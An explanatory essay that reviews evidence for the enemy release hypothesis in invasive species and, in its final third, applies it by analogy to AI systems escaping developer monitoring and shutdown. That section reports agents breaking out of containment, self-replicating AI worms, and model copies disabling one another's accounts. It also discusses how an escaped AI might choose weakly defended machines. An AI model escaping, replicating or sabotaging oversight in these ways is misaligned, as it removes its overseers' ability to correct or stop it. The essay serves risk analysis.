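The houndstongue experiment had a similar outcome. Schultheis cited houndstongue as a plant whose population grew faster because insects did it less damage. Williams, Auge and Maron varied specialist insects and disturbance in the native and introduced ranges, then used the results to model population growth. According to Prior and colleagues, escape from the insects contributed little to the population's faster growth in the introduced range, and the plant's response to disturbance contributed much more. Disturbed ground was no more common there than in the native range, but other plants were slower to colonise it.

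### Enemies that did little harm in the native range

A species gains nothing by escaping enemies that were not limiting it. When MacDonald and Kotanen removed the enemies of common ragweed in its native range, the plants hardly benefited. Soil disturbance and crowding by other ragweed plants affected them much more. Ragweed lost many enemies when people took it to Europe, but the loss may have contributed little to its success there.

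The number of enemies a species loses is a poor guide to how much it benefits. Torchin and Mitchell's formula for release compares the total harm that enemies do in the two ranges. A host that goes from 16 parasite species to 7 may escape most of the harm or very little of it, depending on whether it leaves its one dangerous parasite behind.

It is hard to predict whether the most harmful enemy will stay behind. Common parasites travel most easily, as they did with the clawed frog, and parasites that do a lot of harm in total are often common. But sick animals are more likely to die on the journey, and people may choose healthy ones to transport. Colautti and colleagues suggest that introductions may therefore filter out harmful enemies more readily than mild ones.

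The formula treats the harm from different enemies as additive. In the Costa Rican forest, insects and fungi together reduced soapbush survival by more than the sum of their separate effects, so losing both would help the plant more than the formula implies. In other species, one enemy may kill individuals that another would have killed anyway, so losing only one of them would not improve survival.

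Researchers can estimate the total harm in a range without scoring every enemy, by removing the enemies and measuring how much the host gains. Prior and colleagues combined 170 studies that had done this in species' native ranges, with 615 separate results. They left out farms and introduced species, and almost all the experiments took place in natural surroundings. The effect sizes in this table are differences in abundance or total biomass, measured in standard deviations:

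| | Plants and algae | Invertebrates | Vertebrates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Land | 0.38 | 0.75 | 0.69 |
| Sea | 0.90 | 0.95 | 0.96 |
| Fresh water | 1.17 | 0.67 | 1.31 |

An effect of 0.38 means that a typical land plant population without enemies does better than about 65% of populations with enemies, where 50% would mean no effect. For freshwater plants, the figure is 88%.

Most experiments on enemy release have used land plants, the group with the least to gain, which could explain many of the disappointing results. Land plants may still benefit in some cases. Prior and colleagues report that 57% of experiments on plants in both ranges supported enemy release, well above the 24% support for better performance in Jeschke and Heger's tally, which also included comparisons with native species.

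These averages are only a rough guide to invaders, because many of the species in the review have never invaded anywhere. Nearly all the enemies were herbivores and predators, so the results provide little evidence about parasites such as the barnacle that infects green crabs. The figure for freshwater vertebrates comes from a few results on fish. The same effect also looks larger in standard deviations when populations vary less, so more uniform conditions in water could explain some of the difference between water and land.

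A species that suffers badly from enemies in its native range may not escape the damage by moving. Many enemies in water are generalists, so a freshwater plant that leaves its old grazers behind may meet new ones that eat just as much. It is more likely to benefit if it reaches a place with few grazers. Prior's team suggests this could happen when a tropical freshwater plant reaches cooler regions, where vertebrates eat much less of the vegetation.

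### Regulatory and compensatory release

Enemies may also do little harm because the host has good defences. Colautti and colleagues distinguish two ways a host can benefit from losing enemies. In *regulatory release*, the enemies were killing or weakening the host, which does better as soon as they are gone. In *compensatory release*, the host was using resources to resist its enemies, for example by making toxins, and it benefits only when it puts those resources into growth or reproduction instead.

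Some plants make certain defences only when attacked, so an individual that escapes its enemies can start saving resources at once. If plants make a defence whether or not they are attacked, the savings come only as the population evolves, with plants that put less into defence leaving more offspring. A host population can both suffer fewer deaths and save resources if it escapes a predator that killed some individuals and forced the rest to defend themselves.

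Exclusion experiments are poor at detecting compensatory release. If researchers spray a well-defended plant with insecticide for two summers in its native range, its growth will barely change, because it had few insects to begin with and still puts resources into defence. The researchers might conclude that insects don't matter to the plant, even if its descendants would grow much faster after a century without them. A better test is to grow plants from the native and introduced ranges side by side and compare their growth and defences.

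Colautti and colleagues judged in 2004 that most of the evidence was for regulatory release, and they questioned whether using slightly fewer resources for defence could make a species dominant. But Li and colleagues treat the shift of resources from defence to growth as the core mechanism of the hypothesis. The evidence on leaves does little to support this view. The meta-analysis of invasive plants found no overall change in their defences, and in Fridley's study of 27 invaders, most leaf traits shifted in the same direction as those of native plants.

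It is also unclear what kind of release losing specialists should cause. Colautti's team expected mainly compensatory release, because hosts that evolved alongside an enemy tend to be well defended against it. But in Prior's meta-analysis, specialist invertebrates reduced populations of land plants and land invertebrates more than generalist invertebrates did. If that is typical, escaping specialists should often bring an immediate benefit, and exclusion experiments should be able to detect it.

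### Harmless species lose enemies too

Introduced species that stay rare also lose enemies, so enemy loss alone cannot explain why a species becomes invasive. It may still determine whether some species spread.

If losing enemies multiplied every introduced plant's yearly growth factor by 1.1, a population that would have shrunk by 5% a year would instead grow by 4.5% (0.95 × 1.1 = 1.045), and would survive only because of its release from enemies. A population that would have shrunk by 30% a year would still die out (0.7 × 1.1 = 0.77), and one that would have doubled every year would spread with or without its enemies. An experiment would find the same proportional benefit in all three plants. It would correctly show that release does not explain why the third plant spreads faster than the others, but it could not show that the first plant depended on release to survive.

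Studies conflict on whether invasive plants suffer less damage than harmless ones. Cappuccino and Carpenter (2005) found less herbivore damage on invasive introduced plants than on harmless ones. *No release for the wicked* (2016), which covers the 61 species in the Michigan field, concluded that release is "not associated with invasiveness". Both results concern damage. When researchers went on to remove enemies in the Michigan experiment, invasive and harmless plants gained about equally.

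Colautti and colleagues proposed testing enemy release within a single species. Researchers would remove the enemies from several introduced populations, some dense and some sparse. If release explains the species' success, the dense populations should gain the least, because enemies were doing them little harm. Spotted knapweed would suit this test because sterilising the soil had very different effects on different populations. Callaway's team measured those effects but did not compare them with how densely the plants grew in each place.

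Losing enemies also helps a species only if it can use the benefit in its new surroundings. Extra seeds do little for a plant in crowded vegetation, and greater competitive ability is of little use on bare, disturbed ground, where numbers depend on how many seeds arrive. An experiment in pots could therefore find a large gain in seed production or competitive ability that has no effect on the wild population.

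### New enemies replace old ones

As the Michigan results suggested, some experiments may have come too late to find enemy release, because researchers mostly study invaders that have had time to acquire new enemies. *When the novelty wears off* calls enemy release "ephemeral" and cites a meta-analysis by Hawkes in which release lasted as little as 50 years. However, Carpenter and Cappuccino studied 35 species and found no effect of time since introduction on herbivore damage.

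Lists of pathogens suggest that replacement is much slower. Among the 124 European plants that Mitchell and colleagues studied, those that reached North America 400 years ago had about six times as many pathogen species as those that arrived 40 years ago. But the earliest arrivals still had 60% fewer than they had in Europe, and the number showed no sign of levelling off. Mitchell's team estimated that full replacement might take roughly a thousand years.

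Both estimates could be right, because a few common generalists can do as much damage as the many specialists a species left behind. Even 50 years may be long enough for release to matter, since many introduced species spread widely in that time.

### Small effects and few tests

In other cases the benefit may exist but be too small to detect in the few experiments done in both ranges. Release is harder to detect than the harm enemies do, because measuring it means comparing the harm in one range with the harm in the other. Suppose plants' weights have a standard deviation of 5 grams, and researchers grow 20 plants with enemies and 20 without in each range. Enemies reduce a plant's weight by 6 grams in the native range and 4 grams in the introduced range, so release is 2 grams. The researchers would detect the 6-gram effect more than 95% of the time, but the 2-gram release only about 14%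 of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting the release, they would need nearly 200 plants in each of the four groups.

Compensatory release may be particularly easy to miss because a plant can spread the resources it saves over several traits. If its seeds germinate 4% more often, its seedlings survive 4% better and each adult makes 4% more seeds, it leaves about 12% more offspring (1.04³ = 1.125). A researcher who tests each trait separately may find no significant difference. Agrawal, whom Colautti and colleagues cite, similarly warns that researchers may see how defence reduces a plant's fitness only when they examine several traits together.

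Experiments can also remove the wrong enemies. Insecticide does not stop deer or rodents. According to the website Invasive Plants Western USA, a 2006 meta-analysis by Parker and colleagues found that native vertebrates reduced the survival of introduced plants three to five times as much as native invertebrates did. An insecticide experiment on cheatgrass would have missed its release from rodents.

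These problems can't explain all the disappointing results. For tansy, houndstongue and the gall wasp, the experiments found some benefit from escaping enemies, but other influences were much larger. Bigger experiments would measure that benefit more precisely, but the other influences would still matter more. In beachgrass and other species where experiments found no benefit, a small one remains possible, but a large one is unlikely unless the researchers removed the wrong enemies.

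### Release that depends on conditions

Defenders of the hypothesis reply that release happens only under certain conditions, so averages over many species make it look weak. Brian and Catford argued in 2023 that its effect on performance depends on the enemies' impact, their diversity and the host's adaptation to them. Counting parasite species measures only diversity, so it misses the impact of a parasite that castrates its host. Adaptation includes defences that use resources, which the host can redirect to growth or reproduction once the enemies are gone (compensatory release).

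In their framework, seven conditions influence these factors:

- the time since the species was introduced
- the supply of resources
- how closely the species is related to the natives
- whether hosts and enemies occur at the same times and places
- the number of separate introductions
- the type of enemy
- how much growth a host gives up for defence

Two experiments can therefore get opposite results and both be correct if one studies a recently arrived plant on fertile soil and the other studies a long-established plant on poor soil.

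An experiment on the African fig fly shows how much the effect of escaping enemies can depend on conditions. This relative of the common fruit fly reached Brazil in the 1990s and Florida by 2005. For *Strength of Enemy Release From Parasitoids Is Context Dependent*, Walsh‐Antzak and Erickson (2025) raised its larvae in vials with larvae of other fly species that have lived in North America for about a century or more. They added parasitoid wasps to half the vials for a day and counted how many adult flies of each species emerged.

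In crowded vials without wasps, fig fly larvae survived at a lower rate than those of a competitor, *Drosophila hydei*. Adding wasps reversed the result, because they killed many *D. hydei* but had no detectable effect on the fig flies. In uncrowded vials, the wasps reduced both species and gave neither a clear advantage. A second competitor, *D. simulans*, did about as well as the fig fly in crowded vials without wasps but worse with them. In uncrowded vials, the fig fly did better than *D. simulans* with or without wasps.

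When fig flies grew alone, wasps significantly reduced their survival, so an experiment without competitors would not have shown any advantage. But the experiment used only five vials for each combination of competitor, density and wasps, and conditions in laboratory vials are very different from those in an orchard. It also tested only whether the fly has an advantage over its competitors, because it did not compare the fly's enemies in Africa and America.

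The fig fly benefited from an enemy that harmed its competitors more. Enemies in the introduced range may help some plants in the same way. According to *Introduced species that overcome life history tradeoffs can cause native extinctions*, white-tailed deer in the United States prefer to graze native plants over three invasive plants that grow among them, including garlic mustard (*Alliaria petiolata*). The evidence for this is disputed, but if the account is correct, removing the deer could make the invaders less successful. A simple version of enemy release predicts the opposite.

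Other invaders succeed although enemies harm them. *Exotic plants accumulate and share herbivores yet dominate communities via rapid growth* describes a New Zealand experiment in which introduced plants had a greater variety and total weight of herbivores than native plants did, and suffered more damage. The herbivores reduced the introduced plants' biomass by 30%. These plants still dominated, which the paper attributes to their rapid growth. Roznik, in *Is invasion success explained by enemy release?*, gives a similar explanation for the Cuban treefrog, which outcompetes native frogs in Florida because it is large, grows fast and tolerates parasites.

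*When the novelty wears off* suggests that the herbivores and pathogens of fast-growing invaders are "hidden allies". An invader that keeps growing while under attack can support large numbers of generalist enemies, which then spread to native plants. In a simple mathematical model, this spread greatly reduced a slow-growing native plant even though the two plants did not compete. The model shows that this can happen, but its numbers are arbitrary, so it cannot show how often it happens in the wild.

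The conditional version of enemy release fits the evidence better than the general one, but it is harder to refute because its defenders can attribute any failure to unfavourable conditions. If each of Brian and Catford's seven conditions could only be favourable or unfavourable, there would be 128 combinations. Zeng and colleagues' 691 comparisons would provide only about five for each combination, even if they were evenly spread. *When the novelty wears off* adds two more conditions, the invader's biomass and its location, which would make 512 combinations.

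Narrower predictions made in advance would be easier to test. Prior and colleagues, for example, predict that release should be most common in groups that enemies strongly limit in the native range, including seaweeds and freshwater plants. They knew of only one experiment on seaweeds in both ranges at the time, in which Vermeij and colleagues found that escaping herbivores had helped the invading seaweeds persist.

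## What the record implies about AI systems that escape human defences

A company that runs an AI system can monitor it, limit its access and shut it down. Some AI researchers worry that a system might manage to keep running on other people's computers, leaving these defences behind much as an introduced animal leaves behind its parasites. Such a system would be a rogue AI, one that acts outside the control of its developer and of anyone else entitled to direct it.

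Sourbut (2026) writes in *Clarifying types of rogue AI activity* that AI systems have already broken into other computers and out of containment, but that full escape remains hypothetical. In the best-known incident, in July 2026, OpenAI was testing AI agents (systems that carry out long tasks on their own) when they broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. About 700 agents took part, according to METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). They were still running in OpenAI's experiments, though, and the attack wound down after many of those runs ended.

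Several writers have already compared AI to invasive species. The World Economic Forum's *AI weeds* (2018) imagined simple algorithms that go rogue and choke the internet. Stone and Stone, in *Python Hunting*, compared abandoned robots, such as driverless taxis, to the Burmese pythons that pet owners probably released in Florida. They mentioned that the pythons have few natural predators there, which comes close to enemy release, but their subject was what regulators can learn from the laws on pythons. Perrigo (2026), in *How Rogue AI Could Act Like an Invasive Species*, made the comparison after the Hugging Face attack.

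TechRadar's *Experts warn 'evolving AI is like an invasive species'* reports on a paper by biologists, which argues that AI systems capable of Darwinian evolution could appear soon. Quillette's *Why AI Is Not About to Go Feral* (2026) is a sceptical reply.

None of these comparisons appears to use the evidence from tests of enemy release. The inferences below extend that evidence by analogy, and nobody has tested them on AI systems. The analogy works roughly like this:

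| Ecology | AI |
|---|---|
| Native range | The developer's computers |
| Introduced range | Computers the developer does not control |
| Specialist enemies | The developer's monitoring, access limits and shutdown |
| Generalist enemies | Security teams, cloud providers, antivirus software |
| Mutualists | Suppliers of computing power, money and maintenance |
| Performance | Survival, number of running copies, ability to act |

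### Whether the lost defence was the one that mattered

As Colautti and colleagues argued, all introduced species lose enemies. Any AI system that left its developer's computers would likewise escape some of the defences against it, so a long list of those defences would be a poor measure of how much it had gained. In the formula for release, the gain depends on how much harm the missing enemies used to do. For an AI system, it would depend on whether any of the missing defences had actually stopped it from doing more.

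Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic says small AI models could soon copy themselves onto everyday devices*, describes a test by the AI company Anthropic on a simulated network of eight machines. The researchers planted a worm, a program that copies itself between computers, on one machine. Its task was to spread and set up a working AI model on every machine. Of the freely downloadable models tested, only GLM-5.2, a fairly large Chinese model, completed all the steps, and it reached all eight machines in four of five trials. Smaller models completed individual steps but not the whole sequence.

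Gregory Kurtzer, who runs the software company CIQ, called the experiment "engineered to succeed" because the researchers had told the programs to spread and had left the machines without passwords. He is right that it can't show how such a worm would fare against real defences, but it does resemble the half of an exclusion experiment in which the plants have been sprayed. The smaller models failed even without passwords on the machines, so something else held them back. GLM-5.2 usually succeeded, so passwords might have made a large difference to it. To find out, researchers would have to run the same models on an otherwise identical network with ordinary protection and compare the results.

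The British government's AI Security Institute uses similar reasoning in RepliBench, which tests separately the tasks an AI system would need to perform to copy itself without help. A system that can't perform every one of them probably can't replicate, but the institute does not claim that a system that passes every test could.

The main limit on an AI system can also change quickly. Anthropic estimated in October 2026 that a small model could match GLM-5.2 by the end of the year. If a model is too weak to use a machine, a password protecting that machine makes no difference, but the same password could become the main obstacle for the model's successor. This is a reason to keep a defence even if tests on current models found that it had no effect.

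### New opponents

Introduced species tend to escape specialist enemies more than generalist ones, and an escaped AI system would probably be in a similar position. It would leave behind the monitoring its developer built for it, but security teams and cloud providers already look for stolen accounts and unexplained computer use. They don't need to know that an intruder is an AI system to cut it off.

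Security experts quoted in Live Science's *AI self-replication hacks 'no longer purely theoretical,' study finds* say that moving a large model's hundreds of gigabytes around a monitored company network would probably create a lot of suspicious traffic. That traffic wouldn't help defenders on networks that nobody monitors, where an escaped system would presumably do best.

Other AI systems could also be opponents. SecurityWeek reports an experiment in which Anthropic asked three copies of the same Claude model to rewrite the same shared software, each in a different programming language. At first, no copy had any indication that the others existed. Within four hours they were disabling one another's accounts and shutting down one another's programs. Copies of one escaped system might therefore hinder one another, as crowded ragweed plants do, though copies that shared a task might cooperate.

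People might also release opponents on purpose. Clark (2026) suggests in *Import AI 467* that humans may need to put defensive AI agents on the internet to act like white blood cells. This resembles biological control and calls for similar caution, because people would be introducing the defenders to a network that nobody fully understands.

### Lost supports

An escaped AI system could lose things it needs, most importantly computing power, just as the European plants in Australia lost flower visitors along with leaf-eaters. Nolan reports that some of the largest models may have more than 5 trillion parameters, the adjustable numbers that make up a model, and that models of this size have to run in data centres.

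Small models need much less. Anthropic's researchers ran a model with 26 billion parameters by splitting it across 15 Android TV boxes, each costing about $55. It worked, but slowly. At the same ratio of boxes to parameters, a model with 5 trillion parameters would need nearly 2,900 boxes, and passing data between so many cheap devices would probably make it too slow to be much use.

Some agents are even easier to copy than a small model. According to *Personality self-replicators*, the files that define certain agents total only about 50 kilobytes, millions of times smaller than the files of a large model. But these agents still need a model to run them. If a company owns that model, it can close the account, so an agent that copies only its own files has not escaped this defence.

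A model by Crawley and Tanaka (2026), in *Ecology of AI Agents*, makes it possible to weigh lost enemies against lost supports. It describes a population of N running AI systems that work together to add more. In each round the population loses a fraction μ of its members, for example because someone detects them or their computing budget runs out. The joint attempt to expand succeeds with probability p, which rises with N because a larger group can do more work. Success adds κ new systems for each existing one. The expected change per round is

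N(κp − μ)

so the population grows only when p is greater than μ/κ.

In one illustration, 16 systems have a 10% chance of success but need 20% to replace their losses, so the population shrinks. Because larger groups succeed more often, a population of more than about 463 would grow. If escaping some defences halves the losses, the required chance falls to 10%, and 16 systems are enough to break even. But if the escaped systems also find computing power harder to get, and each success adds only half as many new ones, the required chance returns to 20% and the threshold to about 463. If the rate at which the population would gain systems when every attempt succeeds (κ) fell as low as the rate at which it loses them (μ), it couldn't grow at any size.

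A population that shrinks below some critical size and grows above it shows what ecologists call a strong Allee effect. Small founding groups often fail in nature too, as most of the smallest flocks shipped to New Zealand did. Crawley and Tanaka conclude that a safety test on a few agents can't show that a large group would be harmless. Their numbers are illustrative, though, and nobody knows where the threshold lies for real systems. They also assume that the share of systems lost stays the same as the population grows, but a larger population might well be easier to detect.

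How an AI system escapes could matter as much as which defences it leaves behind. *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) distinguishes AI agents that people release deliberately from agents that spread on their own initiative. People who release an agent can pay for its computing power and replace it when it fails. Repeated shipments probably helped the black rat's parasites in the same way.

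### Judging from the successes

Most tests that covered harmless introduced species as well as successful invaders went against the idea that invaders succeed because they escape their enemies. Ecologists who started with successful invaders had found that explanation easy to accept. People who imagine a rogue AI usually start with one that has already spread across the world, which makes it just as easy to attribute its spread to its escape from human defences. A fair assessment would also count the systems that escaped and then ran out of money, crashed with no one to repair them, or lost access to their stolen account the next day.

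The record of real AI incidents may be biased in the opposite direction, towards clumsy attempts, because it includes only the incidents that someone noticed. An invasive plant is easy to see, but an AI system that escaped successfully might hide.

Counts of AI escapes depend on how thoroughly people search. Anthropic found three incidents after scanning roughly 141,000 records of its models' tests, then learned that the scan had missed a set of records containing a fourth. It later widened the search to about 481 million records. Parasitologists had the same problem with introduced animals that few people had dissected. Missing those animals' parasites would make the advantage of escape look larger, whereas missing AI incidents would make escapes look rarer than they are.

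### Where the analogy breaks down

Many enemies that introduced species lost were rare or did little harm, which is one reason the average benefit of losing them is small. Developers build a shutdown mechanism specifically to stop an AI system, so it is much more likely than a typical natural enemy to be what limits the system. In ABC News' *Anthropic warns AI models could soon copy themselves in small devices* (2026), Anthropic warns that a self-copying AI would be hard to stop because "there's no centralized point to shut off". On this point, the ecological record probably understates what an AI system could gain by escaping.

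Defenders can also respond much faster than natural enemies, which may take centuries to catch up with an introduced plant. A security team can find a weakness, write a fix and distribute it worldwide within days. If teams did this reliably, an AI system's advantage from escaping might last days instead of decades.

Fast repairs may help less against AI than against older worms. According to Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, people could stop those older worms by fixing the specific flaws they exploited. The researchers built an AI worm that creates a separate attack for each machine it reaches, so fixing one flaw does not stop it. Many cheap devices are also poorly secured. Anthropic expects a worm based on small models would spread slowly, doubling every few days, but would be hard to eradicate.

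An AI system might also be able to plan its escape, whereas introduced species end up wherever a ship takes them. It could compare destinations, choose computers with weak defences and wait until it had a way to pay for them. Most introduced species never spread, partly because many are poorly matched to their new surroundings. Such a mismatch would be a less reliable protection against an AI system that could choose its destination.

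AI systems also reproduce differently from animals. A few founding animals carry only part of their population's genetic variety, and their offspring have to adapt to the new place by learning or evolving. An AI system can make exact copies of itself, and Bengio, in *How Rogue AIs may Arise*, notes that the copies could pool everything they learn. Anthropic saw a modest version of this when small models left notes for later copies. The success rate at setting up a model rose from 45% in the first generation to as much as 84% in later ones.

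Exact copies share every weakness, so a countermeasure that stops one may stop them all. Variation would remove that shared vulnerability. According to TechRadar's summary of the paper on evolving AI, imperfect controls would favour the variants best at escaping, as antibiotics favoured resistant bacteria.

The last difference is the amount of evidence. Zeng and colleagues averaged 691 comparisons, whereas no full escape by an AI system has been confirmed, and lesser incidents are a poor substitute. Coleman (2026), in *AI Agents Already Escaped Their Cages*, reports that California has sued OpenAI, alleging that it lost control of its agents more than 80 times during testing. Even if the allegation is true and none of those incidents did severe damage, that would be weak evidence of safety. If each incident had a 1% chance of leading to disaster, there would still be a 45% chance of having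 80 incidents without a disaster (0.99⁸⁰ ≈ 0.45). Future incidents will also involve more capable systems.

### Why a small average benefit is not reassuring

AI systems that escape human defences could pose a serious risk even if they usually gained little by escaping, because the average outcome is a poor guide to the worst case. Their gains may usually be small if the ecological record is a fair comparison, since species that lose their enemies usually get little or no measurable benefit.

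Averaging log response ratios can hide a rare but very large effect. Suppose that 99 of 100 introduced species gain nothing from losing their enemies and that one becomes 1,000 times as abundant. The average log ratio is ln(1,000)/100, or 0.07, which is a gain of about 7%. A reviewer could reasonably report that enemy release has a negligible effect on a typical species. But if all 100 species began equally abundant, there would now be about 11 times as many individuals in total, and about 91% of them would belong to one species. The average log ratio is a good measure of what usually happens, but someone responsible for preventing damage needs to know how large the rare effects can be.

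Repetition makes a rare outcome more likely. If each escape independently had a 1% chance of causing severe harm, 100 escapes would have a 63% chance of causing it at least once. The harm might also be permanent. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) warns that people may be unable to regain control after a single powerful AI system escapes.

*Could a single rogue AI destroy humanity* describes a scenario exercise in Washington in which the players noticed that an AI had gone rogue but took a few months to unplug all the servers. By then a very capable AI was hiding on a few computers elsewhere, and the players lost. The outcome of such an exercise mostly reflects what its players believe, so it is not evidence that this would happen. The scenario also requires that a very capable AI can run on a few computers. At present the most capable models depend on data centres and would lose the most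 by leaving them, while the models that could run on someone else's television box are much weaker. This is probably the best reason to think that a severe escape is unlikely for now, but it will weaken as small models improve.
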